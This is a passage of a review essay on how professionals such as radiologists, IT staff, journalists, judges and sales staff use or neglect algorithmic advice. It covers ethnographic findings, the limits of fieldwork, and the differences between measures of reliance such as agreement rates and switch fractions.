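Junior and senior workers seem to have sent problems back for different reasons. The problems that junior workers sent back took their peers about nine minutes longer to solve than the ones they attempted, which suggests that the juniors were struggling. The problems that senior workers sent back took no longer to solve than the rest. In interviews, senior workers said they trusted their own understanding of the company's systems and felt responsible for any damage. One with 13 years' experience said,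 "We cannot blindly run the executor script."

The supervisors had checked that the tool's list contained the right instructions for every problem, so sending a problem back always counted as a failure. In ordinary work the list may lack the right answer, and running the wrong instructions can take down a server, so the senior workers' caution may have been more sensible than their scores indicate. The researchers also could not assign experience at random, and staff at different grades received different problems. However, the pattern held within the middle grade, so the difference in problems is an unlikely explanation.

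### Is an artificial task a fair objection?

Artificiality matters less when an experimenter wants to know whether a mechanism exists. Holstein and his colleagues chose distorted pictures because the task needs no specialist knowledge, which makes it easier to attribute a change in behaviour to the bonus. They studied a conflict between effort and accuracy that could arise for anyone who can either accept an answer or work one out, including a doctor. Their experiment can show that payment affects how people resolve that conflict, but not how much effort it takes a tired radiologist to look at a scan again, or what reward would make the second look worthwhile.

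Studying professionals solves only part of the problem, because they bring their knowledge and habits but not their usual working conditions. The IT workers used their own laptops and worked on problems modelled on real ones. But the company set the four-hour limit to avoid significant time pressure, and supervisors stopped the workers from talking to each other. These were good ways to isolate the tool's effect, but they also removed the workload and advice from colleagues that might determine whether anyone uses it on a normal day.

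### Direction, size and what nobody has tested

Experience is the factor most clearly linked to a reversed result. The same tool was associated with worse performance among junior IT workers and better performance among those with moderate experience. This finding concerns performance rather than reliance, however, and both junior and senior workers neglected good advice. Performance pay raised reliance in one large experiment and apparently lowered it in older ones, but the experiments also differed in their tasks and algorithms, so payment alone may not explain the difference.

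The evidence on imagined stakes supports only a change in the size of the laboratory result. Students chose the algorithm less often for services where the imagined consequences were serious, but about half still chose it. The groups for each service were too small to establish that a majority rejected the algorithm for any of these services.

These experiments don't test the effect of real consequences, because none of them randomly varied what would happen to a patient, a customer or the professional's own career after a bad decision. Experiments on accountability come closer by varying whether people must justify their choices, but explaining an answer to a researcher is much milder than explaining a missed cancer.

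## What do ethnographers see people do with algorithms at work?

The physicians and IT workers in the experiments could make mistakes without harming a patient or taking down a server. Ethnographers watch professionals at work, where mistakes can have these consequences. They often find that managers have installed an algorithm but staff mostly don't use it. But in one hospital, ethnographers also found a department whose doctors disliked working without their algorithm.

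### Three departments with similar tools

From January 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists at a hospital they call "Urbanside" look for breast and lung cancer and assess the bones of children whose growth or puberty was late. They took detailed notes on more than 1,000 cases. Urbanside trains doctors, so radiologists often explained their reasoning to students, and the researchers could record thoughts that a doctor working alone would not say aloud. The researchers also watched cases without AI to learn how the doctors reached a diagnosis on their own.

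In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before seeing the tool's result, as already described for mammograms. The tools did not explain their results, which usually differed from the radiologists' opinions in each department. Each tool used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples.

| Diagnosis | Main evidence | Tool's output | Usual response to a disagreement |
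|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | CT scan | Circles around suspected nodules | Investigate, and often change the diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Mammogram | Shapes marking suspected cancers | Look briefly and keep the first opinion |
| Bone age | One X-ray of the hand | An age in years and months | Look again at the same X-ray and keep the first opinion |

### How the lung radiologists checked a mark

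A CT scan shows the chest as a stack of cross-sections called slices. The radiologists scrolled through the thicker slices for an overview and then through the thinner ones, looking for small white circles. Some were nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous, but healthy tissue and bone can look much the same in a single slice. The radiologists therefore followed each circle through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule stops abruptly. One doctor became less worried about a three-millimetre nodule when she saw that it had been the same size five years earlier.

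The radiologist then clicked an icon to display the tool's circles. If neither the doctor nor the tool had found a nodule, the doctor felt more confident in reporting that there were none. "Any time that happens, it puts a big smile on my face," one said. More often, the tool had circled something the radiologist had not reported. The radiologist then went back to the scan to do some or all of the following:

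1. Zoom in on the circled area and scroll back and forth through the slices around it.
2. Change the contrast to judge the area's size, shape and density.
3. Compare older scans to see whether the area had changed.
4. Reject the mark, accept it, or combine it with the first opinion to reach a new one.

Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices", meaning anything an expert does to relate the tool's claim to their own. In one case, the tool circled three areas that a radiologist had not flagged. He examined each one, rejected the first and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist quickly recognized that two unexpected circles marked bits of bone that stick out into the chest and can resemble nodules.

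None of this explained why the software had circled a spot, but the radiologists could still judge whether the circle was right because the scan contained enough other evidence to check it against. This suggests that people can make good use of unexplained advice if they have an independent way to test it.

The checks took extra time, even in simple cases, and the department was already under pressure to work quickly. Lebovitz and colleagues did not time the checks, so their study can't show whether a typical one took ten seconds or several minutes. The radiologists thought the extra time was worthwhile. One, who had moved from a hospital without such a tool, called it "mission-critical". When the results failed to load for another radiologist, she messaged the technician, then phoned, and worked on a different case while she waited. Eventually she reluctantly wrote the report without the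 tool. Her effort to get the results is better evidence that she valued them than her usual clicking of the icon, since radiologists in every department looked at their tool's output.

Vendors tend to promote these tools as time-savers. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who believe this may allow less time per case, which would discourage the checks that made the lung tool useful.

### Ignoring the output and accepting it without thought

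The breast radiologists had spent years dismissing most unexpected marks as false alarms. One of them said of the tool, "It's actually just another step for me to do."

The tool also had little influence when it did not mark an area that had worried the radiologist. One doctor explained that she could not cancel a biopsy, the removal of tissue for testing, just because the software had found nothing. The radiologists thought an extra mark was probably a false alarm and did not see a missing mark as a reason to stop worrying, so neither kind of disagreement did much to change the diagnosis.

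The tools may also have differed in how well they addressed the doctors' main worry. Lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, which a circle on the scan helps prevent. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to spot it. Their tool addressed this question by marking only areas it classified as malignant, but it gave no reasons and marked many spots the radiologists considered harmless.

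The children's radiologists had been enthusiastic about their tool. They thought estimating bone age was a simple matter of comparing an X-ray with textbook pictures, and so well suited to a computer. But the textbook has one picture for each year of age, while the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and the radiologists did not know how to interpret the extra precision. Once, a doctor put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, while the tool put it close to 10. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer. Developers could produce maps showing which parts of an X-ray had most influenced this algorithm's result, but Urbanside had not installed them.

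In published tests, the bone-age tool had matched radiologists' judgments of whether a child's development was normal more than 95% of the time. At Urbanside, its bone ages roughly matched the radiologists' in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be true because two different bone ages can both fall within the normal range. Some of the disagreements that frustrated the radiologists may have made no difference to the children's treatment.

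Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung radiologists' use of AI "engaged" and the other two departments' use "unengaged". Unengaged use can mean ignoring the output or accepting it without much thought. In a judge-advisor experiment, ignoring it would give a weight of advice near 0 and accepting it a weight near 1, yet in both cases the person has not compared the output with the evidence. The researchers conclude that unengaged use is close to automation. This fits unthinking acceptance, because the tool in effect makes the decision. But in most of their unengaged cases, the radiologist ignored the tool and made the whole diagnosis, which is nearly the opposite of automation.

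Engaged and unengaged use are also somewhat hard to tell apart. The chest radiologist counts as engaged after quickly dismissing two circles as bone, while a breast radiologist who dismissed marks as normal scarring counts as unengaged, although she too had a medical reason. The clearer difference is that the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds after seeing the output, while the others rarely did.

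### Newsrooms and courts

The radiologists at Urbanside were positive about AI and were disappointed when it did not help. Christin, by contrast, found people who wanted to keep algorithms at a distance. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* reports that she observed five newsrooms between 2011 and 2015, three in Paris and two in New York. In 2015 she added four criminal courts, one French and three American. Her interviewees included reporters, editors, judges, defence attorneys and probation officers.

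The newsrooms had programs such as Chartbeat, which shows how many people are reading an article, how long they spend on it and how often they share it. Managers had these programs installed on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow the figures. In some newsrooms, writers did not use the programs, and a few avoided them on principle. One writer reported having access to the statistics but not looking at them obsessively, telling Christin, "I find it kind of stressful."

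The courts had risk-assessment tools, which use information such as criminal history to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or fail to appear in court. Supporters hoped the scores would help courts identify low-risk defendants to release, which would reduce overcrowding in jails. Many judges and prosecutors did not use the tools. Some doubted their reliability because for-profit companies had made them. A former prosecutor said of the tools that "the output is only as good as the input", and preferred to look at what defendants had actually done.

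Chartbeat does not recommend a decision, so it counts as algorithmic advice only loosely. A court's risk score is much closer to the advice in a laboratory experiment. Christin compared newsrooms and courts because they are so different, and was struck by how similarly people behaved in them.

*Algorithms in practice* groups their behaviour into three "buffering strategies", or ways to limit an algorithm's effect on daily work. Foot-dragging means delaying or doing as little as possible, as a writer might by leaving the dashboard closed. Gaming means manipulating the numbers, as a probation officer might by adjusting doubtful answers on a form until it produces the desired risk score. Open critique means arguing that the tool is unreliable or unsuitable, as the former prosecutor did.

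People who game a number have to pay attention to it, unlike people who simply don't use the tool. Suppose an editor rewards writers for high traffic, and a writer responds with misleading headlines. The writer has resisted the purpose of the traffic software, which was to help journalists understand their readers, but the software has still changed the newspaper. "Resistance" can therefore include cases where software has quite a large effect on people's work.

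Researchers have found a similar gap in other courts. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, a study of judges in four large American criminal courts, reviews earlier qualitative work and reports consistent evidence that courts adopt risk scores without fully using them in decisions. It also notes that court staff have mixed opinions of the scores and some use them more than others. An average can hide this variation, since a score could have the same average influence in a courthouse where half the judges follow it and half ignore it as in one where every judge gives it a little weight.

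### Why an organization would keep a tool that staff ignore

Christin calls this decoupling, a lasting gap between an organization's formal adoption of a tool and what its staff do in daily work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977).

Meyer and Rowan begin with society's expectations about what a proper organization looks like. People expect a large company to have a personnel department, for example, and a university to teach certain subjects. Outsiders see an organization that meets these expectations as legitimate, meaning proper and deserving of support. Legitimacy helps it obtain money, staff and protection from criticism, whether or not meeting the expectations improves its work.

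But the procedures that look right to outsiders may get in the way of the work. An organization could drop them and lose legitimacy, or enforce them and make the work worse. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations often avoid this choice by keeping the formal structure and letting daily work go on separately. This arrangement lasts only if nobody checks closely, so managers avoid detailed inspection and assume in good faith that employees are doing their jobs.

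The theory fits Christin's newsrooms and courts well. She found that managers and executives often stressed how "data-driven" and modern their organizations were. A court with a risk tool can show the public that it is doing something about bias and overcrowding, even if few judges read the scores. The judges keep their discretion, so both they and the managers get something they want, which helps explain why the gap can persist.

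Other professions may have the same gap. *Human Resource Analytics and HR Practice*, a doctoral thesis on data analysis in personnel management, describes analytics as having gained symbolic legitimacy in the profession while remaining only loosely connected to everyday work.

An employer may have bought an unused tool for reasons other than appearances, however. The mammography tool at Urbanside is an example. Lebovitz and colleagues report that in 2003 the American government required insurers to pay for the use of AI in breast cancer screening, and that many screening centres then bought it. Hospitals therefore had a financial reason to buy such tools, and published research suggested that the tools might improve detection. A hospital could have bought one hoping to find more cancers, and its radiologists could then have found it unhelpful.

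A gap also has to last to count as decoupling. The mammography department had owned its tool for several years, and its radiologists had settled into ignoring it. The children's department had introduced its tool only in 2018, shortly before the fieldwork began. Lebovitz and colleagues think the radiologists there might still develop ways to check the results.

### Not using, pretending to use, and using for something else

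Decoupling can look quite different between employees. A writer who never opens Chartbeat is not using it. A salesperson who tells the boss that an algorithm found a customer, when the lead came from a lunch, is using the algorithm symbolically. The salesperson wants others to believe the algorithm was used, but it has no effect on whom the salesperson calls.

People may also use a tool for something other than its official purpose. Suppose a judge decides to release a defendant and then cites a low risk score to defend the decision. The score did not affect the decision, but citing it may protect the judge from criticism. If the score had been high, the judge might not have mentioned it.

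These differences are hard to see from outside. The breast radiologists at Urbanside opened the tool's results, found little of value in them and rarely changed their diagnoses. This could look like symbolic use, but Lebovitz and colleagues do not show that the radiologists were trying to impress anyone. To distinguish this from pretence, a researcher has to know what people were trying to do, and long observation and interviews can help with that.

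Pachidi, Huysman and Berends (2016), in *Playing the Numbers Game*, give an example of people using a system for their own purposes. They spent 24 months studying account managers, who sell to business customers, at a large telecommunications company. The company paid a yearly bonus for meeting sales targets and based each target on how much revenue a manager's customers might bring in. The managers wanted low targets, so they argued every year over whose customers had the most potential.

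The account managers recorded their work in a customer database that their superiors and other departments could see. The database was officially meant for managing customer information and coordinating sales. They sometimes used it to show what they were doing, but at other times they played "numbers games" that hid their activity. It mainly kept records rather than giving advice, but the example shows that the same entry can both coordinate work and influence how a manager judges an employee.

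### A sales department that pretended

The best-documented case of symbolic use comes from what appears to be the same company. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020) summarizes a two-year study of about 100 account managers. The managers had built relationships with customers through frequent lunches and trips to sporting events, and kept track of customers' family lives. The company then brought in data scientists, who knew little about sales, to predict customers' needs from large sets of past data.

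*Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists* (Pachidi and Huysman, 2024) describes how account managers and data scientists at the company disagreed about what kind of information mattered and how people should use it to make decisions, as well as about the accuracy of the predictions. An account manager who has known a customer for ten years might find a prediction based on past purchases shallow, while a data scientist might see the account manager's knowledge as a collection of anecdotes. The two groups were unable to combine their approaches.

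The account managers said they were using the algorithm to find sales opportunities, but they largely continued to work as before. Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2021), in *Make Way for the Algorithms*, call this "symbolic conformity". Employees might do it to avoid an argument, or because they expect the new system to disappear eventually.

The data scientists had their own reasons to make the project look good. They hid how little the account managers used the algorithm and told management that it was a great success. After both groups reported that the new approach was in use, management introduced it fully. The company later made the account managers redundant.

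Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that pretence should protect the old way of working, because it satisfies managers without changing the work. Here it seems to have done the opposite. Managers took apparent use as evidence that the algorithm worked, and the company closed the gap between formal adoption and daily practice by changing the practice.

Cambridge Judge Business School concludes that the workers harmed themselves by pretending. That is plausible, but we can't tell from a single company what would have happened if they had objected openly. Management might have ignored the objections or dismissed the account managers sooner. *Crunching the numbers* (Pachidi, 2016) also describes symbolic adoption and its unintended consequences in a telecommunications sales department. These publications appear to come from the same fieldwork, so they count as one detailed case rather than separate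 confirmations.

The case shows that an employer can't safely treat employees' reports of using a tool as evidence that it works. The account managers' sales during this period came at least partly from their old methods. An employer who credited those sales to the algorithm would have overestimated how well it could perform without the people it was replacing.

### Where discretion goes

Employees may also resist a tool because of what it reveals about them. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Undark's *A Calculating Look at Criminal Justice* (2018) reports that Brayne's university studied algorithms at the Los Angeles Police Department. At both fieldwork sites, supporters presented algorithms as more objective and efficient than human discretion.

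Police officers and legal professionals resented the algorithms partly because they feared that software would take over the skilled part of their jobs (deskilling) and that managers would watch them more closely. They responded by stalling and by obscuring data, making records incomplete or hard to interpret.

Fear of surveillance can lead workers to resist an algorithm, but most laboratory experiments leave this motive out. Suppose a police force uses officers' location records to plan patrols. A supervisor can use the same records to see who took a long break, so an officer might switch off the tracking device even with no objection to the patrol plan. In a judge-advisor experiment, the participant's manager never sees the answers, so this motive cannot affect how much weight the participant gives to advice.

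Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive technologies move discretion to less visible, and therefore less accountable, parts of an organization rather than eliminating it. Suppose a court expects judges to follow a risk score in routine cases. The judges have less freedom, but staff must still decide how to record an old arrest or a missed hearing, and either entry could change the score. A defendant's lawyer can challenge a judge in open court but may never learn about the choices staff made when recording the case.

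If staff adjust the inputs until the score supports the decision they want, counting overrides would also overstate the tool's influence. The final decision would match the score, so the court would appear to rely heavily on the algorithm, although staff had made the important choice when they adjusted the inputs.

A later study of predictive policing supports the argument that discretion survives, but not that it always becomes harder to see. *Algorithmic crime prevention* finds that the effect of crime predictions depends on how the police use them, and that officers' discretion remains important in daily work. It also finds that using algorithms does not necessarily make policing more distant from the local community.

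### Tools that write as well as score

The newsrooms, radiology departments and telecommunications company all used tools that counted, marked or predicted something. Christin, Lebovitz and Pachidi did this fieldwork before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so their findings can't show whether people treat generative AI, which produces text, images or code, the same way.

Employees seem likely to treat generative AI in some of the same ways. They could open a chatbot to satisfy a manager and then write the report alone, or accept a draft without reading it carefully. But they can also easily use a public chatbot for work without their employer's approval, whereas in the newsrooms Christin studied, managers adopted software that some writers avoided. Staff might rely on a chatbot every day even if their employer has no formal policy on it. An ethnographer who studied only the tools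 that management had bought would miss this unapproved use.

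## What can a workplace ethnography establish, and what can it not?

Lebovitz and colleagues observed 1,000 or more diagnoses, which provide a lot of evidence about how radiologists at one hospital treated their tools. They provide much weaker evidence about radiologists in general, and observing another thousand at the same hospital would not make it stronger.

### How many cases are enough?

In *How many cases do I need?*, the sociologist Mario Small (2009) imagines a researcher who finds a woman matching the typical American in age, education, marital status and income, and asks her whether Turkey should join the European Union. Nobody would take her answer as the average American's opinion, even after another 200 hours of interviews. Small argues that an "average" neighbourhood chosen for fieldwork can't represent neighbourhoods in general for the same reason, and the same would be true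 of an average hospital.

Finding out how common something is requires a survey. Small calculates that estimating a percentage to within five points at the usual 95% confidence level takes 385 randomly chosen people from a very large population, or 278 from a population of 1,000. By the same arithmetic, if a country had 1,000 mammography departments with an AI tool, a researcher would have to visit 278 of them to estimate the share that ignore it, which would take one ethnographer more than 230 years at ten months per department.

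Even an ethnography of a single site can show that a practice exists. For example, if one department sets aside the output of a well-tested tool, then good published results don't guarantee that a tool will be used.

One site can also support a claim about how something works. Small borrows a distinction from the anthropologist Clyde Mitchell between statistical inference, which goes from a sample to a population, and logical inference, which explains why two things go together. An ethnographer who sees breast radiologists ignore a tool might guess that all breast radiologists ignore theirs. By Small's standard this is a poor hypothesis, because the ethnographer has no reason to think other departments are similar. A better one has the form "when X occurs, whether Y will follow depends on W". For example, when a tool disagrees with a doctor, whether the doctor reconsiders may depend on having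 other evidence to check the tool against. The researchers watched the lung radiologists check their tool this way, so they had a reason to expect the same elsewhere, though the hypothesis still needs testing at other sites.

Small recommends choosing each new case based on the last. A researcher looks for a similar case to see whether the same thing happens, then for one that differs in a way that should change the result. The work can stop when new cases bring no surprises, which researchers call saturation. Small and his students used a version of this method to study how mothers at New York day-care centres made friends with each other. After a few dozen interviews with mothers of different incomes and ethnic groups, they had found six or seven routes, including fundraisers and compulsory meetings, and later interviews added no more. This kind of study can list the routes to friendship,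 but it can't give the percentage of friendships that began at a fundraiser.

### Looking for cases that do not fit

Ethnographers also test an explanation by looking for people it doesn't fit. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, give the example of Matthew Desmond, who worked as a forest firefighter and concluded that a rural, working-class upbringing had prepared his colleagues for the job. He became more confident in this explanation when he met a less competent firefighter from a middle-class, urban family. A city-raised man who excelled at the job would have been a harder test.

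Laboratory experiments can provide counterexamples to an ethnographer's explanation. The bone-age radiologists had little to check their tool against except the same X-ray and textbook, and they usually kept their first opinion. People who guess the size of a crowd also have only the same photograph to check against, yet they move towards the algorithm's figure. So people don't always ignore advice they can't check. The explanation may apply only to experts who are confident in their own judgement, or to people who will be held responsible for a mistake.

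Fieldwork can reveal variables that experimenters left out. Participants in a typical judge-advisor experiment get no new evidence before they answer again, whereas the lung radiologists re-examined the scan in new ways. An experimenter could test whether this matters by letting half the participants consult more evidence after they see the advice.

### Checking talk against conduct

Jerolmack and Khan use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the mistake of inferring what people do from what they say. They cite Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian's study of American employers, whose answers to a vignette survey suggested that 61.7% would call back a black applicant with a criminal record. When such men applied for real jobs, 14.7% of employers called them back.

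People can also behave better than they say they will. In research published in 1934, Richard LaPiere made 251 visits to American hotels, restaurants and campgrounds with a young Chinese couple, and only one business refused to serve them. When he asked the same proprietors six months later whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes. Researchers therefore can't correct for the gap between what people say and what they do by assuming that people always exaggerate their good behaviour.

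This is a problem for vignette experiments about algorithms and for ethnographers who rely on interviews, but less so for judge-advisor experiments, which record what participants do with advice. Jerolmack and Khan therefore see ethnography as closer to experiments, and interviews as closer to surveys. But they also want evidence that a research setting resembles the setting a claim is about, and counting a crowd on a website does not obviously resemble working a shift in a radiology department.

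Watching people does not always explain their behaviour. Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, call it naive to believe that someone who observes a situation knows why people acted as they did. A radiologist who glances at a mark and moves on may be in a hurry, or may have recognized a harmless scar. To find out which, an ethnographer has to ask, or overhear the radiologist explaining the case to a student.

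What people say can also matter even when it is untrue. *Interviews and Inference* (Tavory, 2020) describes the argument that talk is itself a kind of action. The account managers falsely said they were using a sales algorithm, and their managers acted on what they said. An interviewer might have recorded a successful adoption, but long observation showed that the account managers kept to their old routine and only pretended to use the algorithm.

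Algorithms are also hard to study because often neither the user nor the ethnographer can see how the software reached its result. Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, argues that researchers can still include such algorithms in their fieldwork and learn about the opacity itself. They can follow what changes when software, people and institutions interact, or compare settings to find what is distinctive about each tool. They can also use an algorithm to gather qualitative data, for example by asking a judge to talk through a risk score on the screen. The judge might describe the score as a useful warning or as an insult to professional skill. These methods can establish what a tool means to its users, but not whether its scores are accurate.

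### What the three departments can and cannot separate

Comparing departments within one hospital rules out some explanations for why only the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds. Attitudes to AI, the tools' failure to give reasons, the employer and the law were much the same in all three departments. Lebovitz and colleagues also found that senior and junior doctors used the tools similarly. A study of the mammography department alone could not have ruled out these explanations.

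Other differences between the departments are harder to separate.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly revised diagnoses after seeing the output | Yes | No | No |
| Uncertainty before seeing the output | High | High | Lower |
| Workload | High, with strong pressure to work quickly | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Up to seven or eight bone ages a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
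| Evidence for checking the output | Many CT slices, older scans | Eight images, older mammograms, health records | One X-ray and a textbook |
| Time since the tool arrived | Several years | Several years | Less than two years |

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three factors may matter: whether the tool reduces the doctor's uncertainty, how much time pressure the doctor is under, and how much the other technology can show. The table shows that high uncertainty is not enough to make doctors use a tool, because the breast radiologists were highly uncertain and ignored theirs. They also had several years' experience with it and a fair amount of other evidence to consult, so neither of those is enough on its own. Perhaps doctors need both the evidence and the time to look at it. That would fit all three departments, but only one department used its tool, so several other combinations would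 fit as well.

A difference in the tools' accuracy is another possible explanation, because tools with similar published performance may perform differently on Urbanside's patients. If the mammography tool raised more false alarms there, its users may have ignored it for that reason alone. To separate these explanations, a researcher could look for a mammography department that has the same tool but twice as much time per patient.

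### Effects that observation cannot measure

Urbanside's radiologists formed an opinion before they saw the tool's output, so an observer could see when a diagnosis changed afterwards. But a doctor may notice something new on a second look even without a tool, and the researchers had no comparison group of doctors who looked twice without one. The tool may also affect the first opinion, since a radiologist who knows that software will check the scan might search it less carefully.

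The cases without AI that the researchers watched are not a good comparison group. Some came from satellite locations with different equipment, where the patients may differ from those at the main hospital, and others came from technical outages. Without random assignment or some other sound comparison, we can't know what diagnoses the patients in the AI cases would have received if the tool had not been used.

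The size of the effect is also unclear. Lebovitz and colleagues write that the lung radiologists "regularly updated their initial opinion", which is not a rate. Even an exact count of changed diagnoses would not show how many of the changes the tool caused.

Without information on patients' later health, it is also unclear whether ignoring a tool made diagnoses worse. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back for more images because of a suspicious area that the tool had not marked. A colleague examined the new images and judged the area benign. Following the tool might have spared the patient the extra imaging, but the benign finding was only another doctor's opinion.

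### Four objections

Critics may suspect that ethnographers choose workplaces where there is conflict. A department that uses its new software without incident makes a less interesting article, so published fieldwork may contain more resistance than ordinary workplaces do. Small quotes a similar complaint about research on immigrants who keep up ties across borders. Critics of that research said that its case studies described these immigrants in detail but provided little information about those without such ties.

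Choosing sites at random would not solve this. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, say that random sampling is not usually viable when researchers can study only a few cases, so they must choose deliberately. An unusual site may also be the most informative. Small imagines a poor neighbourhood where the mayor pays mothers extra if they marry, which would let a researcher study poverty and policy together when a typical neighbourhood might not. These are good reasons to accept claims about how something works, but they don't justify counting published ethnographies and concluding that most staff resist algorithms. To explain why people neglect a tool, a researcher also needs a site where people use it. Without the lung department, Lebovitz and colleagues might have concluded that doctors can't make use of unexplained advice.

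People may also behave differently when a researcher is watching. Jerolmack and Khan reply that an act is hard to keep up during long fieldwork. They cite Sudhir Venkatesh, who came to realize that much of what he first saw and heard in a public housing project was disingenuous. Over time, people there gave him information he could verify and let him watch them negotiate with the police, when they could not put on a show for him. Radiologists with 100 patients to get through probably have little time to perform either. Being watched would presumably have made them look more conscientious, if it affected them at all. The neglect in the mammography department is therefore quite believable, because the doctors dismissed the marks while someone took notes, but the lung radiologists' careful checks are more open to doubt.

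A third worry is that software changes faster than researchers publish. The fieldwork at Urbanside began three years before the findings were published. The tools stayed the same while the researchers were there, because American rules do not let an approved clinical AI system keep learning, and vendors need further approval for updates. That made the observations easier to interpret, but they may not hold for a later version.

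In *Algorithms as culture*, Seaver proposes studying an algorithm as part of a wider system of people and technology, without trying to isolate a single algorithm. The mammography department shows why this can help. The vendor had updated the tool many times, but the doctors' low opinion of it came from years of experience, presumably some of it with older versions. A better version might therefore go unused for some time. Habits can also change: Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that the radiologists they followed rejected fewer of their tool's findings by the second year. An ethnographer who left after a few months would have missed the change.

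The most serious objection is that an ethnographer can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Time pressure could explain both why doctors ignore a tool they can't stop to check and why they accept its output without question. A theory the researcher brings to the site can cause the same problem. Small criticizes one well-known approach to case studies for relying on a ready-made picture of society, such as one of domination and resistance. An ethnographer who expects resistance could interpret it as defiance when workers leave a dashboard closed, and still see resistance when they open it by assuming they are only pretending to use it.

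Ethnographers can answer this objection only by saying in advance what would prove them wrong. The explanation based on the lung department can be tested. The hospital could give lung radiologists a similar tool for single chest X-rays, with no slices or older images to consult. If they still regularly changed their diagnoses after seeing the tool's marks, that would mean access to other evidence had not made the difference.

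## Do advice weights, override rates, usage logs and surveys measure the same thing?

Anyone testing why people neglect a tool must first decide what counts as neglect. An experimenter might measure how far people move towards the tool's advice, a hospital manager how often they override it, and a software company how often they open the tool. The same people using the same tool can score high on one measure and low on another.

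### One hundred cases

Suppose staff make 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and a tool recommends an answer each time. Without seeing the recommendations, staff would have given the same answer as the tool in 85 cases. After seeing them, staff switch to the tool's answer in 5 of the other 15 cases and keep their original answer in all 85.

Staff and tool now give the same answer in 90 cases. The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the algorithm's output for whatever reason, is therefore 90%, and the override rate is 10%. The tool changed only 5% of all decisions, although a manager might conclude from the agreement rate that staff rely heavily on it. The 5% figure can also mislead, because the tool could have changed only 15 decisions, and it changed a third of them.

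Experimenters often report the switch fraction alongside the agreement rate. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats the switch fraction as the stricter measure. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, likewise judge whether people relied on a system appropriately only from cases where they initially disagreed with it.

The agreement rate can hide large differences in influence. If staff would have matched the tool in only 60 cases, and changed their minds in 30 of the other 40, agreement would still be 90%, but the tool would have changed six times as many decisions.

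A researcher needs each person's first opinion to calculate a switch fraction but, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out, does not need the correct answer. An employer without records of first opinions could instead run the tool on every case and hide its output from staff in a random half. In the example, staff would match the tool in about 85% of the hidden cases and 90% of the visible ones, and the difference of five percentage points is the tool's effect.

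### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

None of these figures shows whether people were right to change their minds. To measure appropriate reliance (following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice), a researcher also needs to know the correct answer in each case.

Suppose the tool was right in 9 of the 15 disagreements and staff were right in the other 6. Two teams could each switch 5 times with quite different results:

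| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the tool was right | 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Kept their answer when the tool was wrong | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Correct final decisions in the 15 disagreements | 11 | 5 |
| Agreement rate over all 100 cases | 90% | 90% |

Without the tool, each team would have got 6 of the 15 right. The tool therefore helped the careful team and slightly harmed the careless one, even though the agreement rate is the same for both.

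Raees and Papangelis call the first row's measure relative AI reliance and the second row's relative self-reliance. Researchers need both because someone who accepts every recommendation scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two losses, one from following advice too often or too rarely and the other from misjudging which cases to follow it in. The careless team suffers from both. If it always followed the tool, it would get 9 of the 15 disagreements right instead of 5, but the careful team gets 11. Telling staff to trust the tool more would recover part of the loss, and only better judgement about individual cases would recover the rest.

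Published figures for appropriate reliance are hard to compare because researchers define it differently. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 use an older definition based only on the advice and the final decision. Under that definition, someone who makes a mistake alone and then sees the tool make the same mistake counts as relying on the tool too much, although it did not cause the error. Another 10 also consider the person's first opinion and leave such cases out.

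The same behavior can get different labels. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out the possible sequences of first decision, advice and final decision. A person who first decides wrongly, gets wrong advice and then decides correctly shows "appropriate reliance" under the older approach and "beneficial under-reliance" under another.

Some reliance scores also depend on how well people know their job. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts a final decision as appropriate reliance if it matches an expert's answer, and notes that in a yes-or-no task with fixed advice, this measure equals the joint performance of person and AI. An expert who never looked at the advice could therefore get a high score.

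### One hospital system, several measures

The pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues provides several measures from one set of workplace records. It covers 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024 at eight sites that introduced clot-detection software from 2019 to 2022. When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. The agreement figures come from the 53,880 scans with both a software prediction and a radiologist's diagnosis.

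Radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's flags for clots and 97% of its negative results. This gap doesn't show which kind of result influenced them more, because clots are rare and radiologists would agree with most negative results even if they ignored the software. A radiologist who diagnosed clots at random in a tenth of scans would agree with about 90% of the negative results and only 10% of the flags.

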